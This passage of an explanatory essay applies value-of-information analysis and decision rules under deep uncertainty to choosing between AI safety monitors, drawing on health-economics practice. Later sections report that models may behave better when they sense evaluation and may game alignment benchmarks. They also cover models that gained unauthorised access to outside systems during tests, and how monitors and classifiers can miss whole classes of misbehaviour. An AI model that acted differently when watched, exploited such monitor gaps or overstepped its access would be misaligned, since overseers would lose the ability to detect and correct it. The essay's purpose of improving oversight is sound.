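| 1 | 23.2% | 13.0% | 36% | B | $0 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 20.9% | 85% | B | $0 |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 62.0% | 99% | C | $17,000 |

Before the audit, the company considers the two base rates equally likely. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of the higher one falls to 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.726), or 5.3%. B would then lose $8,600 a month on average, which the company avoids by running no monitor. If the audit finds three or more, C becomes the best choice, worth about $17,000 a month more than B.

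The overall chance of finding nothing is 38.3%, the average of 72.6% and 4.1%, and the chance of finding three or more is 31.2%. The audit is therefore worth

$$0.383 \times 8{,}600 + 0.312 \times 17{,}000 \approx \$8{,}600$$

a month. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Transcripts audited | Cost | EVSI per month | Net gain over 12 months | Net gain over 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
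| 100,000 | $20,000 | $3,500 | $22,000 | −$9,000 |
| 200,000 | $40,000 | $8,600 | $63,000 | −$14,000 |
| 500,000 | $100,000 | $16,900 | $103,000 | −$49,000 |

The smallest audit, of 100,000 transcripts, could change the choice only from B to C, and only if it found two or more cases. If it found none, the probability of the higher base rate would still be 19%, which is high enough to make B worth keeping.

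If the result stays useful for a year, the best audit size is about 400,000 transcripts, which yields a net gain of about $109,000. Auditing a million would yield a net gain of only $36,000. The audit of 500,000 already provides $16,900 of the $20,000 that perfect knowledge of the base rate would be worth, so auditing another 500,000 would cost $100,000 and add little.

Fixing C's recall at 80% understates the audit's value. In the original example, the recall is either 60% or 100%, and C beats B only if misbehaviour is common and C's recall is 100%. An audit that uses C's own reviewer counts what C would catch, so a high count is evidence of both. When the recall is uncertain, the audit of 200,000 is worth $16,100 a month instead of $8,600. The two smaller audits would then make a small profit even over three months, though the largest would still lose money.

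The company could instead pay people to read random transcripts at $50 each, which would avoid relying on C's recall, but this would always cost more than the information is worth. Even perfect knowledge of the base rate is worth only $240,000 over a year, which would buy 4,800 readings. If 20 transcripts in a million are bad, there is a 91% chance that a sample of 4,800 would contain no bad ones. A sample of 1,000 would cost $50,000 and have an EVSI of about $45 a month.

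### How long a result stays useful

Health economists commonly assume that a decision about a treatment will matter for five to 15 years, according to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*. But a base rate measured on one AI model may be out of date as soon as the company replaces that model. With C's recall fixed at 80%, the three audits in the table take 4.7 to 5.9 months to pay for themselves, so a company that changes models every three months would lose money on all three.

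If the company doesn't know when the next change will come, it can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a new model makes the result useless. Over a year, the result would be useful for 7.2 months on average. The net gain from auditing 200,000 transcripts would fall from $63,000 to $22,000, and the gain from auditing 500,000 would fall from $103,000 to $21,000. The smaller audit would then be slightly better, because less money is at risk if the result expires early.

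Delay in acting on a result also shortens its useful life. The same paper assumes that nine to 12 months pass between the end of a cancer trial's follow-up and a change in what doctors prescribe. A company can move faster than a health service, but if the company takes a month to approve a change of monitor, a result that stays valid for three months is useful for only two.

Prices can also change in the meantime. If the cost of running C fell by 58%, C would rank above B on current estimates, even without new information about misbehaviour. A company that expects such a fall within a few months should include the lower cost in its estimates before valuing an audit.

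Some measurements remain useful after a model is replaced. A new model may misbehave more or less often than the old one, but reviews and replacing a stolen credential take about as long as before. The old base rate is also weak evidence about a similar new model, so an analyst can include the old count at a reduced weight, as with a power prior.

### Choosing what to measure with

Each of the uncertain numbers needs a different kind of study:

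| Unknown | Measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Random audit | Finds few cases when misbehaviour is rare |
| Recall | Planted test cases | Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot |
| Harm averted per catch | Reviews of past incidents | Past incidents may not resemble the next one |
| Chance of a very large loss | Structured expert elicitation | Nobody can check the answers soon |
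| Cost of a review | Timesheets | Could not change the choice on its own |

A random audit can be a single exercise or a permanent arrangement, like OpenAI's review of 5% of unflagged activity.

Planted cases are an efficient way to test recall because the tester knows which transcripts are bad. If C's recall is 60%, it has only a 0.6% chance of catching all ten of ten planted cases, so ten cases would almost settle whether its recall is 60% or 100%. This assumes that planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. A monitor that catches 60% of real cases but 90% of planted ones would have a 35% chance of a perfect score. Planting more cases would help only if the analyst knows how much easier they are to catch. Jackson and colleagues' guide shows how to compare the value of biased and unbiased data by including the possible bias in the model as another uncertain input.

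C's recall can affect the choice only if misbehaviour is common, so it makes sense to estimate the base rate first and plant test cases only if that rate is high.

Asking experts is also a kind of study, and an analyst can put a value on it in the same way. Suppose a panel judges whether a catch averts $10,000 or $100,000, and whichever is true, the panel has an 80% chance of getting it right. The company starts from a 20% chance of $100,000. If the panel says $100,000, which happens 32% of the time, that chance rises to 50%, and C beats B by $31,500 a month. If the panel says $10,000, the company keeps B. The panel's advice is worth

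$$0.32 \times 31{,}500 \approx \$10{,}000$$

a month, a little over a quarter of the $36,000 that certainty would be worth. An elicitation that cost $30,000 would pay for itself in three months. The hard part is judging how often the panel would be right, which is what Cooke's seed questions are meant to test.

An estimate can also combine several weak sources. Jackson and colleagues studied a model that uses surveys, registers and experts' beliefs to estimate how common HIV is among men who have sex with men in London. They calculated how much the estimate would improve with more data of each kind, and how to weigh that improvement against the cost of collecting the data. An AI lab with audits, planted cases and incident reports could use the same approach.

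### What to run in the meantime

Running B for a year without reconsidering would be worth about $1.25 million on average. The next table shows how much better or worse three other plans would be. Each begins with a month of measurement and uses the result for the remaining eleven months.

| Course | If C's recall is known to be 80% | If C's recall is 60% or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Run no monitor for a month while auditing 500,000 old transcripts | −$18,000 | +$95,000 |
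| Run B while doing the same audit | +$86,000 | +$199,000 |
| Run C for a month as a trial | +$159,000 | +$316,000 |

Waiting with no monitor means giving up the $104,000 a month that B is expected to provide. When C's recall is known, a month's wait costs more than the audit gains. In both columns, the company would do better to run B during the audit, since the audit doesn't require B to be off.

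The trial is the best option in the table even though C is the worse choice on current evidence. The month-long trial costs the company $57,600, the difference between the expected net benefits of B and C. Auditing a million old transcripts would provide the same information for $200,000. The trial is cheaper because catching problems in live traffic prevents harm, whereas the harm in old transcripts has already happened. With recall known to be 80%, the information is worth $19,700 a month, or about $216,000 over eleven months, which leaves $159,000 after subtracting the trial's cost.

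The table leaves out B's own alerts, which are a free source of information. The company knows that B catches half of all bad transcripts, so it should expect one confirmed alert a month if two transcripts are bad and ten if 20 are. A month of B's records would therefore nearly settle the base rate. Using them to choose again after a month would be worth about $201,000 over the rest of the year, in either column. On these assumptions, the company has no reason to pay for the audit. C's trial is still the best course if C's recall is uncertain, because B's alerts can't show how good C is.

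Few real companies know a monitor's recall so well. If B's recall could be either 50% or 5%, one confirmed alert a month could mean two bad transcripts or 20, and the company would need an audit or a trial to find out which. Before paying for either, it should check what it will learn anyway from the monitor it already plans to run. Whichever monitor it chooses, it can keep using new records to reconsider the choice, so all these options are worth more than they appear when only one review is counted.

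### When waiting is right

Running B first works in the example because the company can drop it at any time without penalty. Suppose instead that B needs $500,000 of unrecoverable engineering work, and leave C aside. Deploying B immediately would be worth 12 × $104,000 − $500,000 = $748,000 over the year. The company could instead wait a month, audit 500,000 old transcripts, and build B only if the audit finds at least three bad ones. That would be worth about $883,000 after paying for the audit. Waiting is now better by about $135,000, even with a month without a monitor, because the company will probably avoid spending the $500,000 if misbehaviour is rare.

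Anything else that makes a decision slow or expensive to change has a similar effect. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* points out that if reversing an approval is costly, new evidence is worth less to a health system after approval than before.

Waiting can also be right when deployment would destroy the chance to learn. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* calls early adoption of medical technology a "research killer". Once every patient can have a new treatment, its manufacturer has little reason to pay for another trial, and few patients will agree to be assigned the old one.

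Some monitors create the same difficulty. When a monitor blocks an action, nobody sees what the agent would have done next, so the company can't tell how much harm the block prevented. If staff avoid tasks that trigger alerts, the traffic the company wanted to study changes too. The company can avoid some of this by first running the monitor silently for a few weeks, recording what it would have blocked while another monitor provides protection. It could also introduce the new monitor in a random half of its teams and compare them with the rest. With only two to 20 bad transcripts a month, this comparison would provide little evidence about harm, but it could measure delays and interruptions well.

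### How health systems combine adoption and research

Health systems have two formal options between approving a treatment and rejecting it. Under "only in research", the health service covers the treatment only for patients in a study. Under "approval with research", every eligible patient can have it while researchers collect more evidence. For a monitor, the equivalents would be a limited trial and a full deployment with a planned audit.

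Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, set out when NICE should use each option. They reduce the decision to seven questions:

- Does the treatment look cost-effective on current evidence?
- Would approval commit large sums that nobody could recover?
- Does more research look worthwhile?
- Could the research go ahead after approval?
- Will time settle some of the uncertainty anyway, for instance through a price cut or a new rival?
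- Taking all this into account, is the research worth more than it costs?
- Is early approval worth more than whatever it would prevent researchers from learning?

Approving a treatment that looks worthwhile can make a necessary trial impossible. In that case, Claxton and colleagues compare what today's patients would gain from approval with what future patients would lose without the evidence. If the loss is larger, the treatment should be available only in research. Large irrecoverable costs can justify the same restriction, or rejection, even if the research could go ahead after approval.

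They also describe the opposite case, in which a health system approves a treatment that looks like poor value because researchers can learn some things about it, such as rare side effects, only through wide use. Approval is justified only if the evidence is worth more than the loss from using the treatment in the meantime. C's trial meets the same condition, since the information is worth several times what the trial costs.

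Uncertainty also affects the price a health system should accept. If the system can restrict a treatment to research, it should approve the treatment outright only at a price below the one at which the treatment breaks even on average. The manufacturer can then cut its price, accept a smaller market for now, or do the research before launch. A company buying a monitor could offer its vendor the same choice.

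*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes a case in which the best decision depended on how quickly an approval could be reversed. When NICE assessed a drug combination for advanced kidney cancer, only 156 of the 861 patients in the main trial had died, so the combination's effect on survival was very uncertain. If NICE could fully reverse an approval, it was best to approve the combination and reassess it after 18 more months of follow-up. If reversal took six months longer than assumed, it was better to withhold approval until the data arrived. At half the assumed price, withholding approval was no longer worthwhile, even if NICE could never reverse its decision to approve.

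A value-of-information analysis can also show that a study would be too large. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examined a procedure for repairing complex aneurysms (bulges in the body's main artery). So few patients need it that perfect information would be worth only about £11 million across Britain, too little to justify a long and expensive trial. Most of the uncertainty concerned deaths from the operation, which a trial with short follow-up or a well-designed observational study could measure. The paper concluded that the health service should offer the procedure only in research until such a study was done.

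### Whether health bodies act on these analyses

In 2020, an ISPOR task force published two good-practice reports to make the methods easier to use. The first explains the ideas to people who fund treatments or research. The second gives analysts step-by-step algorithms for calculating the expected value of perfect, partial perfect and sample information, and the expected net benefit of sampling.

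ISPOR had reason to try, because health bodies had used the methods rarely and unevenly. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) reviewed British reports published between 2004 and 2013. Of the 203 that contained a systematic review and an economic model, 25 used value-of-information analysis and only four calculated EVSI. More recently, *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found no study of those treatments that calculated EVSI or the net benefit of sampling. Most analyses therefore estimate what perfect information would be worth but don't check whether any real study would justify its cost.

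NICE's own decisions show a similar gap. Claxton and colleagues reviewed all 184 NICE appraisals up to January 2010. Twenty-nine included a research recommendation in the final guidance, of which 25 limited the technology to use in research and four approved it with research. None of the 29 recorded any discussion of irrecoverable costs. Some of the vaguer recommendations looked like what critics had called a "polite no", a rejection phrased as a request for evidence. NICE also had no budget to commission the research it asked for, and no credible way to punish a manufacturer that failed to do it.

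The record elsewhere in Europe is similar. In *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe*, Drummond, Federici and colleagues (2022) studied seven countries that pay for some medical devices on condition that someone collects more data. The countries had run 78 such schemes in about five years, most without a formal comparison of the costs and benefits of the alternatives. French and Spanish schemes made devices widely available during the research, and none ended with the device being withdrawn. This is partly because the devices already looked better than the alternatives when they entered the schemes, and partly because health systems find it politically and practically hard to take away something people already use.

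People are reluctant to use value-of-information analysis for several reasons. The first ISPOR report, which Drummond and colleagues quote, says the analysis is perceived as complex, slow to compute, hard to interpret and unable to account for some important uncertainties. Research funders have said that using it would take considerable money, expertise and planning. *The INVEST project*, which investigated how researchers design clinical trials, also found less support for it than for simpler methods of using earlier evidence. There has been some progress towards using it, such as the pilot in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, which tested whether value-of-information estimates could help American cancer researchers choose between proposed trials.

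Unlike a health service, a lab can often fund the study, make the decision and switch the monitor off without asking anyone else. But its staff may still grow attached to a monitor, or fear being blamed for removing one. Drummond and colleagues advise deciding at the outset what will happen when a scheme ends, though they found few European examples of this. Before a month's trial of C, the company could write down its decision rule. Assuming C's recall is either 60% or 100%, the rule should be to drop monitoring after four or fewer confirmed catches, choose B after five to 15, and keep C after 16 or more.

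## When the probabilities themselves cannot be trusted

All the results for monitors A, B and C, including the decision rule for C's trial, depend on figures that somebody chose: two possible base rates, two possible harms and the odds on each. Health economists can often defend such choices with trials on hundreds of patients, but for a rare and severe AI failure there may be no trials, records or agreed theory. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned to game them during training. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

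Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model itself. Simulation does not solve this problem, because 10,000 draws from ranges that are too narrow will give a precise result with the same error, and the value-of-information figures will be wrong too. If the company had never considered that a catch might avert $100,000, it would have calculated that studying the harm was worth nothing. Overconfident analysts will therefore tend to conclude that they have little to learn. A lab also has a stake in the answer, and may settle on ranges that favour the monitor it already wanted.

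Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that the company's choice implies probabilities even if it doesn't state them. If it runs no monitor when it could run B, it is acting as though the expected harm were below $100,000 a month. If monthly harm can be $20,000, $200,000 or $2 million, as in the example, this requires at least a 56% chance of the lowest level, even if the company rules out the highest. If it runs C, it is acting as though the expected harm were above $500,000 a month. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had probabilities and maximised expected utility. If the company writes its probabilities down, colleagues can at least object to them.

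A choice does imply odds, as the reply says, but implied odds aren't evidence. Savage's conditions are also open to dispute. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many sensible people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain that preference. Someone who feels the same way about AI failures might accept a range of probabilities but no single one. They would then need another way to choose when different values in the range favour different monitors.

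### One chance in 57,000

The company has assumed that a catch never averts more than $100,000. Suppose it now allows a small probability *p* that a catch averts a loss of $1 billion. C beats B once the average harm averted per catch exceeds about $45,500, which happens when

$$28{,}000\,(1-p) + 10^9\,p > 45{,}500 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \text{about } \frac{1}{57{,}000}$$

Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 57,000 chance of such a loss per bad transcript from a 1 in 570,000 chance, at which B would still be the better choice. The company's records can't be used to settle this, because at 11 bad transcripts a month, it would need about 1,300 years without such a loss to show, by the rule of three, that the chance was below 1 in 57,000.

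The tail also distorts the value of information. If the company puts the chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 in 10,000, its best choice is C, and the value of learning the exact harm per catch rises from $36,000 to about $94,000 a month. Almost all of this value comes from the chance of learning that a catch averts only $10,000, in which case the company could switch back to B and save $117,000 a month. But no study can establish that. A review of past incidents might show that ordinary catches avert $10,000, yet the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss would remain and add $100,000 to the average. The company would keep C whatever the review found about ordinary harms, so the review would be worth nothing.

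A false alarm could also cause a disaster. It might stop an agent that was about to fix a critical fault, and nobody can rule out a $1 billion loss as a result. C raises 1,200 more false alarms a month than B and makes only 3.3 more catches. If a missed case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, B becomes the better choice again once each false alarm has about a 1 in 4.4 million chance of causing an equally large loss. An analyst who includes a remote catastrophe for one kind of error therefore has to explain why the other kind can't cause one.

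### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) made the general case that rare disasters can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. He called a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. By this definition, a lognormal distribution has fat tails, while normal distributions, gamma distributions and any distribution with a fixed maximum have thin tails. An analyst can cut off the extreme values of a thin-tailed distribution at some point and still get nearly the right average, but this is not guaranteed in general for a fat-tailed one.

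He argued that tails become fat because people have to estimate the structure of the problem from limited experience. In a standard example from statistics, a quantity follows a normal curve with a known mean and spread, and the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the mean and spread must instead be estimated from ten observations, the chance that the next value lies more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about 1 in 2,000. The chance is higher mainly because ten observations are weak evidence about whether the true spread is much larger than the estimate.

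Weitzman estimated roughly a 5% chance that the Earth would warm by more than 10°C over about two centuries, and a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. He averaged the upper limits in 22 studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, then allowed for greenhouse gases that the warming itself would release. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and said that his argument didn't depend on the precise numbers. In his theoretical model, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the future becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how bad a catastrophe can be. He set that limit with something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole, so the policy depends heavily on a number that nobody knows.

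Fat tails can cause trouble for the monitor company even without a $1 billion loss. Suppose each catch averts at least $10,000, and the chance that it averts more than *x* dollars is

$$P(\text{harm} > x) = \left(\frac{10{,}000}{x}\right)^{a}, \qquad \text{average harm} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{a}{a-1} \quad (a > 1)$$

| Tail exponent *a* | Average harm per catch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $30,000 | B |
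| 1.3 | $43,000 | B |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | C |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | C |
| 1 or less | No finite average | |

If the company had put a dollar value on 100 catches and estimated *a* at 1.3, the 95% range for *a* would run from about 1.05 to 1.55. The average harm would be about $230,000 at the low end of that range and $28,000 at the high end. Even 100 well-documented incidents, more than most companies will ever have, would not be enough to decide between B and C.

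William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that Weitzman's point about choosing distributions was important but that the infinite result holds only under limited conditions. In 2011 Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that produces the infinity, that an extra dollar becomes limitlessly valuable as people approach ruin. If that value has any ceiling, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

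A company can't lose more than it owns, so its own losses have a ceiling. If ours is worth $50 million, a $1 billion disaster costs it only $50 million and other people bear the rest. The chance needed to justify C then rises from 1 in 57,000 to about 1 in 2,900. For an outside reviewer who counts everyone's losses, the ceiling is much higher and harder to defend, so Weitzman's problem is more serious for the reviewer. Both replies still leave the probability unknown.

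### Maximin and minimax regret

Some decision rules need only a list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities. The table gives each configuration's net benefit and regret at each level of monthly harm. Regret is how much worse a configuration is than the best choice at the same level of harm. Review cost and C's recall stay at their averages.

| Monthly harm | Net benefit of A | B | C | Regret of A | B | C |
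|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | −$40,000 | −$184,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $184,000 |
| $200,000 | $0 | $50,000 | −$40,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| $2 million | $0 | $950,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,400,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
| **Worst case** | **$0** | **−$40,000** | **−$184,000** | **$1,400,000** | **$450,000** | **$184,000** |

Three reasonable decision rules lead to different choices from the same table. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which is A, because a company with no monitor can't lose money on monitoring. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. Maximizing expected value under the original probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% means choosing B.

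Although maximin looks cautious, it leads to no monitor when applied to net benefit, because net benefit leaves out the harm that a configuration fails to avert. When that harm is counted, the worst month costs $2 million under A, $1,050,000 under B and $600,000 under C, so maximin favours C. Counting it doesn't change how regret or expected value ranks the options. Anyone using maximin should count total losses, but even then the rule considers only the worst case, however unlikely.

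The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in medicine since the early 2000s. A health planner often has no credible basis for a probability distribution, and Manski thinks it is better to admit this than to invent one. He rejected maximin because it judges a new treatment by the worst possibility, which is that it never works. A planner who knows how well the current treatment works would therefore keep it whatever a trial of the new one showed. Minimax regret also counts the loss from failing to adopt a good treatment. Jörg Stoye proved in 2009 that when a trial gives two treatments to equal numbers of patients, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the one with more successes, however small the difference. This agrees with Claxton's view that statistical significance should not decide which treatment to use.

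Manski also pointed out that a planner can limit regret by splitting patients between treatments. If the monitor company ran C on 69% of its traffic and B on the rest, its largest possible regret would fall from $184,000 to about $139,000, assuming that costs and bad transcripts divide in proportion to traffic.

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which outcomes the company lists. If the company lowered its highest level of monthly harm from $2 million to $1.1 million, the rule would favour B. If it added a $1 billion loss, the regret of not having C would outweigh all the others. Deciding whether to list an outcome therefore matters as much as deciding its probability would, but the company can only include or exclude it, not give it partial weight. The Bayesian can also point out that a company splitting its traffic 69 to 31 is choosing as if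 it saw a 24% chance of $2 million in harm and a 76% chance of $20,000.

### Robust decision making and info-gap

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems such as climate policy and water supply. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions in which it fails:

1. List the plans, the unknowns and the measures of success.
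2. Simulate every plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without saying how likely each future is.
3. Search for a simple description of the futures in which a plan does badly.
4. Change the plan to cope with those futures, often by adding a signal that tells people when to switch, and test it again.

The company might choose B as the plan to test and define failure as a regret of more than $100,000 a month. B fails only when the number of bad transcripts multiplied by the harm per catch exceeds about $833,000 a month, as it would with 20 bad transcripts at $42,000 each or two at $417,000 each. The company could keep B and add a rule for switching to C. Because B catches half of all bad transcripts, the company should switch once B's confirmed alerts avert more than $250,000 of harm a month. People who disagree about the probabilities could still agree on this rule, provided they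 accept the recall figures.

The rule does not protect against a catastrophe that comes without warning, because the signal would arrive with the damage. Analysts may also reintroduce probabilities by counting the futures in which a monitor fails. With 11 bad transcripts a month and a harm per catch anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million, B fails in 93% of the futures if the analyst spaces the harm values evenly in dollars, but in 56% if each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. The analyst should report the $833,000 condition and leave out the percentage, because it depends on the spacing.

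Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The analyst works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option fell short of that result, then picks the option that allows the largest error. The company's best estimate is $308,000 of harm a month. If it can accept total losses of up to $500,000, including harm not averted, A stays within that limit until harm is 62% above the estimate, B until 192% and C until 387%, so the company should choose C. If it can accept only $250,000, B stays within the limit until harm is 30% above the estimate, while A and C exceed it even if the estimate is correct. The choice switches from B to C once the limit passes $300,000, so the company has to be able to defend the limit it sets.

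Moshe Sniedovich, a leading critic of info-gap, objected that the method searches outward from an estimate that nobody trusts. A month with $2 million of harm is 549% above the company's estimate, and even C would then exceed the $500,000 limit. Info-gap suits a company that roughly trusts its estimate but doesn't know the size of the error, but it is a poor guide when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

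### When the formula is wrong

All these rules still use the net-benefit formula, which may itself be wrong. The formula treats the base rate as a fixed property of the traffic, but agents may behave better when they think someone is watching. In simulated deployments, Anthropic found signs in some runs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Anthropic took its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, but acknowledged that this selection was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

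Suppose 20 transcripts a month are bad without a monitor, but only two are when the agents know that C is reading them. C would catch one or two in its trial, so the company would switch it off under the rule of dropping monitoring after four or fewer confirmed catches. The number of bad transcripts would then rise back to 20 a month. Keeping C would be worth about $349,000 a month, nearly all of it from deterring misbehaviour. The company could test for this effect by running C silently in a random half of its sessions and openly in the other half. If its agents react this strongly, C should catch about eight bad transcripts a month in the silent half and about one in the open half.

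Monitors can also miss many cases for one shared reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth case. That case happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

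Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the original scan, but if the filter didn't recognise the signs of access in a case, Claude would not have reviewed it, however many transcripts Anthropic searched.

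Shared failures don't change the average number of catches. A monitor with an independent 80% chance of catching each bad transcript and one with an 80% chance of catching all of them average the same number of catches, so the formula values them equally. But if an incident involves 20 bad transcripts and catching any of them would stop it, the first monitor misses the incident about once in 100 trillion times and the second one time in five. The nuclear industry calls this kind of shared failure a common-cause failure and assigns it its own probability. A company can do the same by adding an input for the chance that its monitor misses an entire kind of misbehaviour, or isn't running at all. The second possibility is realistic. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed one of its risk ratings after disclosing a classifier gap that had gone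 unnoticed for eleven months.

Harms that nobody listed are harder to deal with, because an analyst can't give a probability to something nobody has thought of. But an analyst can still use past surprises to estimate how incomplete the list is. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a company has recorded 40 incidents, and six kinds have each occurred once, the chance is about 15%. The method assumes that conditions stay the same, but a new model may change them. It also doesn't estimate how much harm a new kind of incident would do.

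### How far METR could rule out high risk

If the developer's own staff can't measure these risks well, an outside reviewer might still check their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. One claim is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Reading these phrases as 1% and 70% gives a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm, while reading them as 10% and 55% gives 4.5%, fifteen times as much. A further claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that no important route to disaster is missing from the list.

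In October, METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who estimated the monitors' recall from the public version would probably have put it too high.

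Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

Doubt about the methods used to assess a risk limits how much anyone should learn from a reassuring result. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the methods would indicate a low risk 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A low result should then reduce the reader's 10% only to 6.6%. If the methods would indicate a low risk only 5% of the time when it is high, the same result should reduce it to 0.6%.

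METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. But it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if that had been the only evidence. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests.

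For a further review in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could still have disagreed if Anthropic had published all of it.

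A well-informed outsider can therefore support a judgement that the risk is low for the models it has reviewed. In October that support rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so it may not carry over to the next, more capable model. Agreeing that a risk is low also doesn't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, and the company's choice between B and C can depend on that difference.

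### Checking someone else's analysis

A reader who can't verify the probabilities can still find out how much the recommendation depends on them, by asking the analyst to repeat the calculation with other defensible ones. For the company, five versions give:

| Assumption about harm per catch | Best choice | Monthly lead over the next best | Value of learning the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $100,000, otherwise $10,000 | B | $29,750 | $9,000 |
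| 20% chance of $100,000 (the original) | B | $57,600 | $36,000 |
| 40% chance of $100,000 | C | $1,800 | $70,200 |
| Original odds, but $100,000 only if 20 transcripts are bad | B | $9,000 | $95,000 |
| Original, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 billion | C | $272,000 | $94,000 |

A is not the best option under any of the five versions, so people who disagree about which version is right can still agree to run a monitor. They would still disagree about which monitor to run and about the value of a study of harm, for which the estimates differ by a factor of ten. The versions should come from people who actually disagree, because an analyst can easily produce five variations on one opinion.

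The analyst should also report where the choice changes. Goda and Yamada (2021), in *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty*, give a fast way to find these points in large models. They also propose a measure called the decision switching probability, which is the chance that learning an input would change the choice. In the original example, these are:

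| Input | Where the choice changes | Chance that learning it changes the choice | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per catch | $9,100 and $45,500 | 20% | $36,000 |
| Bad transcripts per month | 3.6 and 17.9 | 100% | $20,000 |
| C's recall | 98.7% | 50% | $2,000 |
| Cost of a review | $2 and $180 | 0% | $0 |

Learning the base rate is certain to change the choice, but it is worth less than learning the harm, which probably wouldn't change it. Goda and Yamada describe two inputs with about the same EVPPI, where learning one would change the decision 16% of the time and learning the other would change it 0.13% of the time. The second input's value comes from a rare surprise that would reveal a very large loss, so it depends much more on how the analyst modeled the tail of the distribution.

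A reader who distrusts the analyst's odds will find the switching points more useful than the other two columns. Each input's switching point depends on the averages of the other inputs, but not on the odds the analyst gave to that input. Someone who thinks a catch averts $60,000 on average can see that they should prefer C without accepting the analyst's odds of 20% and 80%.

A single figure, such as an EVPI of $61,000 a month, deserves suspicion when it comes without any of this. The reader should ask what the largest loss the analyst allowed was, how the figure changes if that loss is ten times larger, and whether the analyst fixed the ranges before seeing which monitor those ranges favoured. Having the inputs also helps. The weld-inspection study's figure for the value of perfect testing is probably too high, and nobody could have seen this without the study's inputs.
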